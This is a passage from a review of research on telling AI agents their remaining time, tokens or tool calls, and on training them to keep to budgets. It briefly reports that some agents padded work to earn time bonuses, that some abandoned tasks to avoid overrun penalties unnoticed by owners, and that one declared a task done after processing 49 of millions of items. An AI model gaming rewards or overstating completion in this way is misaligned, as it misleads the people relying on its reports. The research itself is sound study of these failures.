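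Siavoshian and colleagues tested whether the model was using the hidden time signal, a check the negotiation experiments lacked. Accuracy fell to 55.1% when they withheld the signal and to 33.2% when they swapped in times from other cases. The model did worse with a wrong time than with none, so it was acting on the time it was given. The skill did not carry over well to quota resets, a type of decision left out of its training, where the version with the hidden signal got only about half right. Siavoshian and colleagues also point out that ordinary code is more reliable for simple checks, such as whether stored data has expired.

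### Timestamps that contradict other clues

Models can also misjudge duration when they are given timestamps. In further versions of their duration test, Wang and colleagues added start and end times to the two responses that the models compared. Sometimes the timestamps showed that the longer response took more time, and sometimes they showed that it took less, as could happen on faster hardware. In the second case, a model had to rely on the timestamps rather than the length of the text to answer correctly.

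| Correct answers | Times agree with length | Times contradict length | Times contradict length, token counts shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 76.8% | 47.7% | 16.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 80.9% | 26.8% | 12.9% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 93.5% | 74.0% | 40.1% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 96.6% | 82.5% | 48.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B | 99.2% | 98.0% | 94.3% |
| QwQ-32B | 99.3% | 99.2% | 99.1% |

The last two are reasoning models, and they followed the timestamps almost every time. The other four often relied on response length instead, especially when the prompt also gave token counts. Those counts were accurate but irrelevant, because the timestamps already showed how long each response had taken. Adding a second number to the context can therefore make a model less likely to use a correct time reading.

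When the times contradicted the length, Llama-3.1-8B cited timing in 99% of its explanations but was right in only 48% of those cases, so citing the times did not mean it had read them correctly. All six models date from 2024 and early 2025, and the two reasoning models did well, which suggests that newer models need not struggle with simple clock arithmetic. The Qwen3 models in TicToc also reasoned, but they failed at a different task, because nothing in the user's question prompted them to think about time.

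### Does "quickly" just mean "briefly"?

Wang and colleagues also tested cues without numbers. They gave the same six models 2,017 questions on general knowledge, mathematics and science, once normally and once with an added plea such as "I'm in a rush and need a quick answer to move forward". Responses got shorter in 17 of the 18 combinations of model and question set, by about 11% on average for the easiest set and 5.5% for the hardest. Accuracy barely changed on the two easier sets. On the hardest it rose by up to 4 percentage points, but that set has only 198 questions.

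Wang and colleagues call this adjustment temporal empathy, but they also suggest a simpler explanation. The words "quick" and "brief" often occur together, so the models may have shortened their answers by association, without using the fact that fewer tokens take less time. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations. The difference hardly matters to a user in a hurry, although an answer a tenth shorter won't save much time.

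Their last experiment, BombRush, was closer to agent work. An agent had to find a bomb on an eight-by-eight grid within 300 simulated seconds. Every token it wrote used up some of that time, and before each move it saw how many seconds were left. Llama-3.3-70B and QwQ-32B wrote less per move as the time ran down. Qwen2.5-72B wrote about 64 tokens per move throughout, which was already short. The distilled DeepSeek model wrote less after its first move in every version of the game, including one with no time limit.

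These results are weak evidence about the effect of the countdown itself. In the comparison version, the agents looked for treasure with no deadline, so the story, the time limit and the time reading all changed together. All four models wrote more per move on average when there was a bomb. The deadline also put little pressure on the agents, since successful runs finished with more than half the time left. The deadline was tighter in a version with a moving bomb, where agents ran out of time in 10% to 30% of runs. In that version, about half of QwQ-32B's reasoning texts mentioned that writing less would save time, while none of Qwen2.5-72B's did.

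### What should the harness show?

Some newer agents can act on the time. GPT-6 Astra kept close to most of the durations requested in AgentTime, even without urgent wording. But those requests were about time, so the agent had a reason to check it. The same agent might still overlook a timestamp in a conversation about hotel rooms. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko themselves cite TicToc as evidence that access to the time isn't enough.

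Telling an agent the remaining time is most likely to help when the agent already knows what to do as time runs short and only needs to recognise when to do it, as GPT-5.1-chat-latest did in the negotiations. If the agent doesn't connect the time with its decision, a more precise reading helps little. The harness could make that connection for the agent. If a reply usually takes 37 seconds, the harness could replace "40 seconds left" with "you have time for one more reply". Sehgal and colleagues did not test this wording, but it would make the decision similar to the one their agents handled almost perfectly under a message limit.

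Urgent language is easier to add than a figure for the remaining time, and it may work better when a deadline is close. A developer who uses it should have the harness add it only then, and should also test the agent with the same wording when plenty of time remains. If the agent still hurries, it is responding to the wording rather than the remaining time.

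## Does telling an agent its remaining tokens or tool calls change what it does?

A harness can report remaining tokens and tool calls as easily as time. Two studies reached opposite conclusions about whether such reports help. *Budget-Aware Tool Use Enables Effective Agent Scaling* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) found that agents did better when they could see how many tool calls they had left. *Does Your Agent Need to Know Its Budget?* (Nabi, Alam and colleagues, 2026) found that announcing a token budget helped agents no more than adding an unrelated sentence to their instructions.

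The experiments differ in many ways, so nobody can yet say for certain which difference matters. The most likely explanation is that Liu and colleagues' agents had real decisions to make about their remaining calls, while Nabi and colleagues' agents had almost none.

### A tracker for tool calls

Liu and colleagues studied agents that answer difficult questions by searching the web. The agents had one tool that returned search results and another that opened a page. Each tool had its own limit, and a run ended when the agent gave an answer or reached either limit.

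Raising the limits hardly changed how much the agents searched. On BrowseComp, the web-research test described earlier, Gemini 2.5 Pro made 13.8 searches per question with a limit of 30 and 14.2 with a limit of 100. Liu and colleagues attribute this to the agent stopping once it has a plausible answer or gets stuck, with no signal that most of its allowance is left.

Their remedy, Budget Tracker, adds two things to the context. The first is a set of instructions at the start, with advice for four budget levels:

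- With at least 70% left, run three to five varied searches at once and open two or three pages.
- With 30% to 70% left, run two or three more precise searches and open one or two pages that fill gaps.
- With 10% to 30% left, run one focused search and open at most one page, to check a single fact or settle the answer.
- With less than 10% left, avoid the tool that has nearly run out.

The second, a short block after every tool result, gives the number of calls used and remaining for each tool. The tracker therefore combines a stated limit, a running count of calls and search advice.

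With a limit of 100 calls per tool, the tracker raised accuracy for all three models (Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4) on all three question sets. The nine gains ranged from 1.0 to 2.6 percentage points. Several were no larger than the variation between repeated runs, but chance alone would rarely produce gains in all nine comparisons.

| BrowseComp, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Limit per tool | Correct | Searches | Pages opened | Cost per question |
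|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain agent | 10 | 10.3% | 7.9 | 0.6 | 5.2¢ |
| Plain agent | 30 | 10.5% | 13.8 | 1.3 | 8.0¢ |
| Plain agent | 100 | 12.6% | 14.2 | 1.4 | 9.9¢ |
| With Budget Tracker | 10 | 12.8% | 8.5 | 1.1 | 6.8¢ |
| BATS | 100 | 24.6% | 87.3 | 13.6 | about 110¢ |

Liu and colleagues emphasise that an agent with the tracker and ten calls per tool did as well as a plain agent with a hundred, at 31% lower cost. But when both had ten calls per tool, the agent with the tracker cost about 31% more, partly because it opened nearly twice as many pages. The tracker led the agent to use more of its allowance, and it found more answers as a result.

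Plain agents' accuracy rose by 2.1 points between limits of 30 and 100, about as much as the tracker added at a limit of 100. Liu and colleagues write that accuracy "barely changes" between those limits, but the claim that plain agents can't benefit from a larger allowance is also a little too strong.

### From tracker to BATS

The last row of the table shows a fuller method, BATS (Budget Aware Test-time Scaling), which uses the tracker's counts to plan the search and decide when to give up on a line of inquiry. It works as follows:

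1. The agent sorts the clues in the question into broad ones that could turn up candidates, such as a profession, and narrow ones that are useful only for checking a candidate.
2. It writes a branching checklist, marks each step as pending, done, failed or partly done, and records how many calls the step used. It keeps failed steps on the list so that it doesn't repeat them.
3. It works through the checklist with the tracker's counts in view, and adds or drops branches as the budget shrinks.
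4. When it proposes an answer, a separate prompt checks every condition in the question against the evidence. Depending on the result and the remaining budget, this check accepts the answer, continues the current line or abandons it.
5. The harness replaces the long record with a summary of what the agent found and what went wrong. The agent then continues, or starts a new attempt with the calls it has left. It makes new attempts even after the check has accepted an answer.
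6. When either tool's limit runs out, a model chooses the best of the accepted answers.

BATS raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy from 12.6% to 24.6% on BrowseComp, from 31.5% to 46.0% on a Chinese counterpart, and from 20.5% to 27.0% on HLE-Search, a set of expert questions that require searching.

The tracker accounts for 2 of the 12 points gained on BrowseComp. The tracker alone raised accuracy to 14.6%. Adding planning and checking raised it to 18.7% when the agent stopped at its first accepted answer, and to 24.6% when it used its remaining calls for further attempts. Planning and checking may also depend on the counts, but Liu and colleagues did not run BATS without the counts.

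BATS costs about eleven times as much per question as the plain agent, so a fairer comparison gives the plain agent repeated attempts and takes a majority vote. BATS still scored higher at every limit Liu and colleagues tried. On the Chinese questions, a version of BATS that stopped at its first accepted answer got over 37% right for about 23 cents per question, while the plain agent's repeated attempts cost more than 50 cents per question for a similar score.

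### Customer service and coding

Liu and colleagues also tried the tracker on τ²-bench, where an agent handles requests from simulated shoppers. With a limit of ten calls, the tracker raised Gemini 2.5 Flash's success rate from 47.8% to 55.5% and reduced its average number of calls from 6.3 to 5.4. The tracker raised the success rate by 2.4 points with a limit of 30 calls and by 4.2 points with a limit of 50.

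The largest gain was in coding. Liu and colleagues ran Gemini 3 Flash Preview on all 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified, using mini-SWE-agent, a minimal harness in which the agent works through shell commands. With a limit of 50 calls, the tracker raised the share of problems solved from 36.8% to 55.4%. The agents used almost as many calls as before (45.7 instead of 46.0) and cost about the same. With a limit of 70, the tracker raised the share from 63.0% to 70.0%.

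The limit clearly restricted the plain agents in this test. They used an average of 46 of their 50 calls per run, and ten more calls raised their score by 16 points.

### A placebo for a prompt

The tracker gave agents more information, but it also added text to their prompts. Language models can respond to changes in wording that are unrelated to the task, so any added text might have changed the results. Nabi and colleagues controlled for this by giving one group an irrelevant sentence as a placebo.

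The agents repaired short Python programs. At each turn, the model submitted a complete program, and the harness ran hidden tests and reported only how many had passed. The main model was a compressed version of Qwen3-Coder 30B, an open model. The main experiment used 136 tasks from HumanEvalFix, a collection of functions with deliberate bugs, and ran each task four times per condition. The study totals 5,835 runs, including those with a second task set, those with a second model, and preliminary runs.

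Nabi and colleagues separately varied whether the harness enforced a cap and whether the prompt stated it. The medium cap was 1,532 tokens, meant to cover about two attempts, and context counted toward it again at each turn. The placebo was a sentence of similar length saying that the task was part of a batch of automated evaluations.

| Condition | Sentence in the prompt | Cap | Runs solved | Tokens per solved run |
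|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | None | None | 73.5% | 13,720 |
| Stated only | Budget | None | 76.5% | 12,136 |
| Silent | None | 1,532 tokens | 53.5% | 1,179 |
| Placebo | Unrelated | 1,532 tokens | 60.7% | 992 |
| Announced | Budget | 1,532 tokens | 57.9% | 1,053 |

Agents told about the cap scored 2.8 points lower than agents given an unrelated sentence as a placebo (95% confidence interval for the difference −6.2 to +0.7). This rules out any sizeable benefit from the budget information itself, provided that the placebo was a fair comparison. Both groups scored higher than agents under a silent cap, by 4.4 points for those told about the cap (interval 0.7 to 8.1) and 7.2 points for those given the placebo (interval 4.0 to 10.5). Without the placebo group, telling the agent would therefore have seemed to help.

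That condition matters because Nabi and colleagues tested only one placebo sentence. They think any added sentence may shift the model's output, but they allow that this one may have changed its behaviour by mentioning an evaluation. If the placebo was unusually helpful, comparing the announcement with it makes the announcement look worse than a comparison with a more neutral sentence would. They propose repeating the experiment with a range of neutral sentences.

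The placebo's apparent effect of 7.2 points also calls for caution because scores differed by more than half that much between two batches with the same prompt. Agents with no added sentence solved 57.4% of runs under a tighter cap of 1,000 tokens, meant to allow one attempt, but 53.5% under the medium cap. A larger cap can only allow more attempts, so the 3.9-point drop must come from chance or some other difference between the batches.

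Even so, under the tighter cap the announcement did no better than no message and 4.2 points worse than the placebo (interval −8.1 to −0.2). On the second set of tasks, 18 programs from the QuixBugs collection, the announcement and the placebo did equally well under the medium cap.

Showing agents their remaining tokens at every turn didn't help either. They solved the task in 58.0% of runs, compared with 58.7% for agents that saw an unrelated system message. Telling agents to plan their work gave 56.5%, and warning them that exceeding the budget would end the attempt gave 54.3%. The stated budget was more than agents could use, because the harness reserved 512 tokens for the next reply and would not start a call without them. When Nabi and colleagues stated the smaller, usable figure instead, the success rate was 58.7%. Each group had only 138 runs, so these comparisons could have missed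 differences of several percentage points.

Agents that were told a budget but not held to it seemed to do slightly better, by 2.9 points, and used 8% fewer tokens per run. But this comparison had no placebo. Fifteen fewer runs reached a hidden safety ceiling of 40,000 tokens, which is enough to explain the whole reduction, so it isn't evidence that the agents used tokens more sparingly.

### What the cap cost

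Capping the budget had a much larger effect than any sentence telling the agent about it. A cap the agent was not told about lowered the share of runs solved by 20.0 points (interval 15.4 to 25.0) and cut the tokens per solved run to roughly a twelfth.

The twelvefold figure depends heavily on the safety ceiling. In the baseline group, 136 of the 544 runs reached it, using close to 40,000 tokens each and together nearly all of the group's 5.5 million. Most of the saving therefore came from shortening runs that failed anyway. With a ceiling of 20,000 tokens, the saving would have been nearer sixfold.

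The cap also stopped runs that would have succeeded. The baseline group solved 400 runs and the silently capped group 291, while the cap saved about 5.1 million tokens. The baseline group used about 47,000 extra tokens for each of its 109 additional solutions, more than three times the baseline average of 13,720. An organisation that needs as many fixes as possible might accept that, while one with a long queue of easy bugs might prefer to use the tokens elsewhere.

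The best size for a cap depends on how much later attempts help. On the QuixBugs programs, agents succeeded in 63.0% of runs with a cap meant for one attempt, 70.8% with a cap for two and 82.4% with a cap for four. On HumanEvalFix, raising the cap from one attempt to two brought no visible improvement, although agents with no cap did much better than agents with either.

### Why do the two studies disagree?

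Liu and colleagues had no placebo group, so extra text or good general advice may explain some of their gains. This is most plausible for the web searches. At a limit of 100 calls, none of Gemini 2.5 Pro's BrowseComp runs without the tracker ran out, so the tracker can't have helped by keeping runs within the limit. It may have encouraged the agents to look further, as Liu and colleagues believe, but the advice to try several varied searches might help even an agent with no budget.

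The customer-service gains may also come from the extra text rather than the counts. Agents without the tracker had identical results with limits of 30 and 50, which suggests that neither limit stopped them, but adding the tracker still improved their scores. The coding gain of 18.6 points is harder to attribute to extra text because it is more than twice the placebo effect that Nabi and colleagues measured, though they used a different model and task. To tell whether the counts mattered, Liu and colleagues would have had to test the advice without the counts, or neutral text of the same length.

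Another possible explanation is that agents can count tool calls but not tokens. Nabi and colleagues raise this possibility and suggest repeating their experiment with a limit on turns. Their countdown is partial evidence against it, because it gave the agents the token count and still didn't help. But a count of remaining calls shows how many steps are left, whereas an agent given a token count must estimate whether another attempt will fit, as the negotiating agents had to do with seconds. One prompt in *Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints* (2026) addresses this by also reporting how many tokens the previous step used and asking the agent to set a figure for the next.

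The evidence closest to a direct comparison of call and token counters comes from two separate experiments that ran mini-SWE-agent on SWE-bench Verified. Liu and colleagues' call tracker produced its largest gain in this setup, whereas Ramp's *Coding agents ignore their own budgets* reports that agents never mentioned a live token counter in over 14,000 messages. This contrast fits the explanation, but the explanation remains conjecture because the experiments also used different models, budgets and advice.

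The advice may matter more than the counts. Nabi and colleagues told agents to plan but not how, and the instruction made no difference. Liu and colleagues' guidance, by contrast, gave specific actions for each budget level. In the timestamp experiments described earlier, detailed rules helped two reasoning models that a general reminder did not. Nobody has tested Budget Tracker's counts and advice separately.

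Counts without such advice may be enough in some cases. *Do Coding Agents Reuse Existing Code or Reinvent the Wheel?* (2026) gave mini-SWE-agent a count of the commands it had used because, without one, agents tended to spend their whole budget exploring and submit nothing. This is an observation from setting up an experiment, not a controlled result. *CodeClash* (2025), a coding competition between models, shows agents their turns and dollars at every step, but some models still often use up their turns. That isn't necessarily a mistake if they have useful work to do until the end.

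The most important effect of telling an agent how many calls remain is probably that it can submit its work before they run out. In mini-SWE-agent, the agent has to submit with an explicit command, so an agent that doesn't know it is on its 49th call out of 50 may run one more test and lose a finished fix. Submitting in time would explain how Liu and colleagues' coding agents solved so many more problems with the same number of calls, although the paper doesn't report how many plain runs ended without a submission.

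Nabi and colleagues' agents had no such decision to make. They wrote a complete program each turn, and the harness tested it automatically. They had no files to explore and no choice between tools that used more or less of the budget. An agent that knew its budget could have written a shorter reply, but with room for only one or two attempts, it had little else to plan. The researchers acknowledge that knowing the budget might matter more on large repositories, where agents have to decide how much to explore. They had planned to run their main test there with leading commercial models, but didn't have the money.

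The choice of models could also have contributed. Liu and colleagues used commercial models, while Nabi and colleagues' results on disclosure come from one open model, because their second, with 4 billion parameters, solved nothing under any cap. But model size can't be the whole explanation, since Ramp's main agent ran on GPT-5.4, a commercial model far more capable than those in Liu and colleagues' web experiments.

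### When the agent should have stopped sooner

A meter that encourages an agent to use its allowance helps only if the agent would otherwise stop too early. *JET* (Choi, Han and Lee, 2026) studied agents with the opposite problem, which often kept exploring a code repository after they had enough information to answer a question about it. In one example, an answer that the researchers forced after the third tool call scored higher than the one the agent gave after 26 more calls.

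Choi and colleagues tried Budget Tracker on two open models with 8 billion parameters, using a budget of 29 calls and adapted advice. They also tried having a stronger model judge after each step whether the agent had enough information. They describe these methods as "either ineffective or costly" for this kind of question. This is the closest to an independent test of Budget Tracker, but it used small models and had a different aim, so it doesn't show which difference made the tracker less useful.

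They argue that the tracker is weak because the number of remaining calls doesn't show whether the agent has learned enough. After three of 29 calls, an agent still has 90% of its budget. Liu and colleagues' original guidance recommends broad exploration at that point, even if the agent could already answer. A lower limit would discourage needless exploration, but it would also stop the agent too early on harder questions, which need more calls.

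### Meters the agent has to consult

Both studies put their readings directly into the agent's context. A harness can instead leave the agent to request a reading, as in AgentTime.

*Agent in a Bottle* (Sonthalia, Puerto and colleagues, 2026) gave agents two such tools, one for tokens and one for time. The agents had to process between 2.6 and 5.6 million items, for example by extracting a product's material from its description. Sending every item to a large model would have cost far too much, so each agent had to build something cheaper, such as a program or a small trained model. Each agent had ten hours and 5 million tokens, with output tokens counting double and cached tokens counting as a tenth. The instructions told the agent to check both tools regularly and warned that the harness would stop the run when either budget ran out.

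Ten models made six runs each. Of the 60 runs, 21 reached the token cap, and eight of those had not produced the required output file. Four of those eight were among GPT-5.6 Sol's six runs.

The other 13 runs that reached the cap had already written their files, so the harness could still score them. An agent loses much less by reaching a cap if it saves a usable result early and uses the rest of its budget to improve it.

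The results cover how the runs ended, not how often the agents checked the meters, so they don't show whether the eight failed agents didn't check or checked and misjudged how much they could still do. One case suggests that misjudgement alone can make a run fail. GPT-5.6 Sol noted in its reasoning that it needed to watch the budget, then started a script that sent thousands of items to the model one after another, and the budget ran out soon afterwards.

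An agent can't check a meter while it waits for a script, but in this set-up the script could have tracked usage itself. Every model response included a usage figure, so a few lines of code could have added these up and stopped the script at a set limit. The agent could also have run the script on a hundred items first and used the meter to estimate usage for the rest.

To find out how much the cap had affected the results, Sonthalia and colleagues repeated the 21 runs without stopping them at 5 million tokens. Some scores rose sharply. On a task scored so that 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, detecting AI-written text, Claude Opus 5's average rose from 0.713 to 0.929 and GPT-5.6 Sol's from 0.500 to 0.800. On another task, judging how well products matched a search, Sol improved only from 0.198 to 0.272 on a different scale.

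Sonthalia and colleagues conclude that poor budget tracking hurt some runs, which is clearly true where an agent delivered nothing. But the repeated runs also had more tokens, so their higher scores don't show what the same agents could have achieved within 5 million tokens by managing their budget better.

Other agents stopped far too early. In one run, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite opened the input file and saw the first 49 lines and a warning that there were more. It concluded that the file had only 49 items, answered those and declared the task done with nearly 4.95 million tokens left. A budget reading would have shown that it had used about 1% of its tokens, but the agent would still have needed to recognise that millions of items were missing.

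## Can models be trained to keep to a budget?

An agent that can see how much of its budget remains may still fail to adjust its work to fit. Developers can train it to do so by giving it tasks with many different budgets, rewarding attempts that succeed within the limit and penalising those that run over. Agents trained this way finish within a stated budget more often than agents that are only shown the remaining amount, but they still sometimes overrun. They can also stop too early if the amount shown is wrong.

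### Limits on a single answer

Researchers first tried to control length in single answers, where a model reasons before it replies and uses no tools. In December 2024, Han and colleagues found that stating a token budget in the prompt shortens the reasoning. In *Agent Contracts*, Ye and Tan (2026) put the saving at 68% of tokens, with a loss of accuracy below 5%. They add that models often exceed tight budgets, so a prompt alone can't enforce them.

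Three methods from 2025 go further. In L1, Aggarwal and Welleck use reinforcement learning. The prompt requests a number of tokens, and the reward is

reward = correctness − α × |tokens requested − tokens used|

where α sets the cost of missing the target. The model gets no count while it writes, so it has to learn to judge the length of its own text.

BudgetThinker does show the model how much of its budget remains, by inserting special tokens as the model writes, and it trains the model to use them. In the third method, s1, software outside the model monitors the length of the reasoning. When the reasoning reaches the limit, the software inserts the marker that ends it. This enforces the limit whatever the model does, but it may cut the model off before it has worked out an answer. If the model tries to finish too early, the software removes the marker and adds the word "Wait", which usually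 makes the model continue.

An agent has a harder problem because it has to spread one budget over many steps. It may also need to limit its tool calls or steps instead of tokens, and each limit requires different behaviour.

### Training one agent on many budgets

*Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints*, a study by researchers at Apple and the University of Oxford, tests whether a single agent can learn to keep to any budget it is given. The researchers trained Qwen3.5 models with 4 billion and 9 billion parameters. They trained a separate agent for each kind of resource, but each agent was trained with six budgets.

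Most of the training was in AppWorld, a simulated set of apps in which an agent carries out a user's requests by writing Python code. The budget limited steps (one block of code each), calls to the apps, or tokens. The prompt stated the total, and the harness reported the remainder after every turn. If the agent went over budget, the harness reported that zero remained and how large the overrun was. The prompt also included advice, such as putting several app calls into one block to save steps.

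The token budgets covered only what the agent wrote. They did not include task descriptions, tool results or re-reading the context, and re-reading accounts for most of the tokens in ordinary agent use. The budgets were also small, at 896 to 3,904 tokens for the larger model.

The researchers measured how often an agent solved the task within its budget, and how often it finished within budget whether or not it solved the task. They set no cutoff for either measurement, so an agent that ignored its budget could keep running.

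The untrained models often failed to solve tasks within budget, even when they could see how much of it remained. With a budget of 36 steps, the larger model solved 37% of tasks within the limit and the smaller one 19%. Under token budgets, the larger model stayed within its limit in fewer than half of its runs.

Those scores were low partly because the models were poor at AppWorld, since 36 steps was a generous budget. The fairer comparison is with agents that trained on the same tasks and saw the same budget reports, but were rewarded only for solving the task. These agents improved, but they used about the same number of steps whatever the budget. The researchers had based the six training budgets on the number of steps this kind of agent used, with the lowest at the 1st percentile and the fourth at the median. For the larger model, those two budgets were 10 and 22 steps, so an agent that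 didn't adapt would overrun the 22-step budget about half the time and the 10-step budget almost always.

The better of the budget-based rewards beat this comparison on both measures. The agents used more steps and tokens when their budgets were larger, especially on hard tasks. They also made more app calls per step when steps were scarce. With 10 steps, three of the budget-trained agents made about 1.9 calls per step, compared with 1.5 to 1.6 when they had 32. The agent trained only on success made about one call per step at every budget, although its prompt contained the same advice. Making more calls per step saves steps but doesn't reduce the total number of calls.

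The agents adapted least to limits on app calls. The number of calls rose sharply with task difficulty but changed little with the stated budget. Their better results under these limits may come more from making fewer calls in general than from following the budget.

### What different penalties teach

The researchers compared ten rewards. In the formulas, R is 1 if the agent solves the task and 0 if it fails, c is its spending divided by the budget, and o is the overrun as a share of the budget (0 if there is none). The function σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^−x) rises smoothly from 0 to 1. The middle columns give the reward for three runs with a budget of 20 steps. The last column shows how far the agent's rate of solving tasks within budget fell below that of the best agent at the same budget, in percentage points averaged over all settings.

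| Reward | Formula | Solved in 10 steps | Solved in 30 | Failed in 30 | Average gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dual | R − o/2 (at most ½), minus a learned price if over | 1 | 0.25* | −0.75* | 2.9 |
| Gate | R if within budget, otherwise 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 3.3 |
| Linear-Cost | R − c/2 (at most 1) | 0.75 | 0.25 | −0.75 | 3.8 |
| Sigmoid-Gate | R + 1 − 2σ(2o) | 1 | 0.54 | −0.46 | 3.8 |
| Sigmoid | R − σ(2(c − 1)) | 0.73 | 0.27 | −0.73 | 4.3 |
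| Exp-Mag | R × e^(−2o) | 1 | 0.37 | 0 | 4.3 |
| Gate-Neg | R if within budget, otherwise −1 | 1 | −1 | −1 | 6.0 |
| Rate | R, minus a learned price if over | 1 | 0* | −1* | 7.5 |
| Trunc | R, with the run stopped at the budget | 1 | Stopped at 20 | Stopped at 20 | 7.6 |
| Linear-Mag | R − o/2 (at most ½) | 1 | 0.75 | −0.25 | 14.0 |

*With the learned price at its maximum.

Developers of large open models already use penalties of this kind. The study takes Gate-Neg from Kimi K3 and Linear-Cost from DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash.

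Agents trained with Gate-Neg generally kept to their budgets most often, but they solved fewer tasks within budget than agents trained with Gate. The reward formulas may explain the difference. Suppose an agent is close to its limit, and one more attempt has a 40% chance of solving the task within budget and a 60% chance of going over. Under Gate, the attempt has an expected reward of 0.4, so it is worth making. Under Gate-Neg, the expected reward is 0.4 − 0.6 = −0.2, so the agent does better by giving up, which earns 0. An owner who checked only how often the agent stayed within budget would not notice the tasks it had abandoned.

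Gate also did better than Trunc, although both reward only success within the budget. Trunc stops runs at the limit, so the agent never practises beyond it. Under Gate, the agent finishes its overlong runs and learns that they earn less reward than successful short ones.

The training method ran each task eight times with the same budget and reinforced the runs that scored above the group's average. If all eight runs overspend and fail, Gate gives them all 0, so none scores above the average and the agent learns nothing from the group. Rate has the same weakness, because its penalty is equal for every run that goes over budget. Dual adds a penalty that grows with the overrun. With a budget of 20 steps, that penalty is 0.05 for a 22-step run and 0.5 for a 40-step run, so the agent can learn to overrun by less even before it can finish on time.

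However, that growing penalty did worst when used alone. Linear-Mag penalizes a small overrun roughly half as much as Sigmoid-Gate does, which may have been too little to keep the model from ignoring the budget.

The ranking of the best rewards is uncertain because most were tested with a single training run per setting. When the researchers repeated Linear-Mag twice with the larger model and step budgets, the three runs differed by around ten points at intermediate budgets. Three runs of Sigmoid-Gate differed by a few points. Linear-Mag still did poorly in these repeats except at the loosest budgets, but gaps of one or two points between the top rewards could easily be due to chance. A developer could reasonably start with Gate, which is simple and came close to the best.

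### New budgets and new tasks

An agent that can keep only to the budgets it trained on would be of little use, so the researchers also tested the agents on new ones. The larger model trained with budgets of 10, 15, 18, 22, 25 and 29 steps and was tested with budgets from 4 to 36. The stronger agents kept their advantage at the new budgets, including those outside the training range. The researchers ran a similar test on agents with limits on app calls. The new token budgets all fell within the training range.

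The step-budget agents also kept their advantage on 417 harder AppWorld tasks, some of which used unfamiliar apps. Without further training, they kept it on ASTRA, a set of 3,116 personal-assistant tasks involving email, calendars and messages. Their training transferred much better than Lin and colleagues' training of a model to estimate its remaining use. But ASTRA was partly familiar to the agents, because the researchers gave it the same Python interface and nearly the same instructions as AppWorld.

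The researchers trained separate agents for a more distinct test, BabyAI, a text-based grid world where an agent finds and moves objects while seeing only the area in front of it. The budget limited turns, and one turn could contain several moves. Grouping moves saves turns, but the agent can't look around between them, and one invalid move cancels the whole group while still using the turn. In one run with a budget of seven turns, an agent planned its route, sent seven moves together and finished in four turns. Budget-based training brought broadly the same improvements as in AppWorld, but the researchers tested the BabyAI agents only at budgets used in training.

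The experiments don't show how much the remaining-budget reports contributed. The agents could have counted their own steps, and the researchers never trained a version without the reports or the advice. Each agent also managed only one resource, with a budget fixed at the start, and none had a limit in money or time.

No agent stayed within budget every time. Rate and Dual raised the learned penalty whenever more than 5% of runs went over budget. But the penalty is capped so that a success over budget never earns less than a failure within it, and overruns can stay above 5% even at the maximum penalty. The paper concludes that "a strict deployment budget therefore still requires a cutoff". Training still helps when there is a cutoff, because the agent is more likely to finish before it is stopped.

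### Training against the clock

A limit in steps or tokens doesn't control how long an agent takes. Ma, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Timely Machine*, propose measuring the computation an agent uses on a task by elapsed time:

total time = generation time + tool time, added over all steps

The best way to use this time depends on how quickly the tools respond. If each call takes 50 seconds, a ten-minute budget allows at most 12 calls, so the agent should think carefully about each one. If the tool responds instantly, the agent may do better by making more calls. In one text adventure game with instant responses, an 8-billion-parameter model scored higher than versions with 14 and 32 billion parameters because it could make more moves in the same time. When every action took about 50 seconds, the largest model did best in all four games tested.

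To teach models to manage time, Ma and colleagues gave Qwen3-8B a tool that reports the elapsed seconds. They first trained it on examples from larger models, including about a million solutions written under various time budgets. They followed this with reinforcement learning, using a reward with three cases:

- A late answer earns 0.
- A wrong answer in the correct format and on time earns a small fixed amount.
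- A correct answer on time earns that amount, a reward for accuracy, and a bonus of λ × sin(90° × time used / time allowed).

The bonus encourages the model to use its time. It reaches 71% of its maximum when the model has used half its time allowance, and about 99% at nine tenths. Because the bonus barely grows near the deadline, the model has little reason to risk missing it to use a few more seconds. But a model that already has the right answer can still get a larger bonus by waiting, which could teach it to pad its work as some AgentTime agents did.

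During training, the researchers also multiplied the generation times shown to the model by varying amounts, to imitate faster and slower hardware. The model therefore had to read the timer instead of learning one fixed speed.

The main test of punctuality measured how long a model took on each question without a limit, then allowed it three quarters of that time. The questions came from AIME and MATH, two sets of mathematics problems, and GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard science questions.

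| Finished on time | AIME | GPQA-Diamond | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 30.0% | 36.0% | 48.0% |
| After training on examples | 46.7% | 48.0% | 56.0% |
| Examples, then reinforcement learning without time limits | 33.3% | 46.0% | 48.0% |
| Examples, then time-based reinforcement learning | 53.3% | 52.0% | 56.0% |

The full training clearly helped, and accuracy under the shorter limit also rose, for example from 42% to 52% on MATH. But the model was still late on nearly half the questions. Most of the improvement came from the examples, and the time-based stage added nothing on MATH. On AIME, the percentages fit a set of 30 questions, which would make the gain from that stage two questions. The time-based stage may mainly help by preserving what the examples taught, because ordinary reinforcement learning undid much of it.

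Models that checked the timer still often finished late. The original Qwen3-8B checked it on 94% of the GPQA-Diamond questions but finished only 36% on time. DeepSeek-V3.2 checked it on every AIME question and finished a third on time. The trained model also checked it every time, but unlike the original, it reasoned noticeably longer when it had more time, which suggests that it had learned to act on the limit.

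In *Zork*, the trained model's average score was 27.5, compared with 2.3 for the original model. Its gains in the games are harder to interpret, because all four test games were among the 16 used for training. It may have learned the games themselves as well as how to use its time.

The ChronoState experiments described earlier show more directly that training can make a time reading useful. The small Qwen model chose the right action in about 37% of cases before training, whether or not the prompt gave the elapsed time, and in nearly 99% after training. When Siavoshian and colleagues put a wrong time into the version with the hidden signal, it chose the action that fitted the wrong time in about nine out of ten cases where that action was available. It also usually followed the hidden signal when a time written in the prompt contradicted it. These were single multiple-choice decisions with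 the time supplied from outside, so they don't show that an agent can learn to keep track of time on its own.

### Running counts built into Claude models

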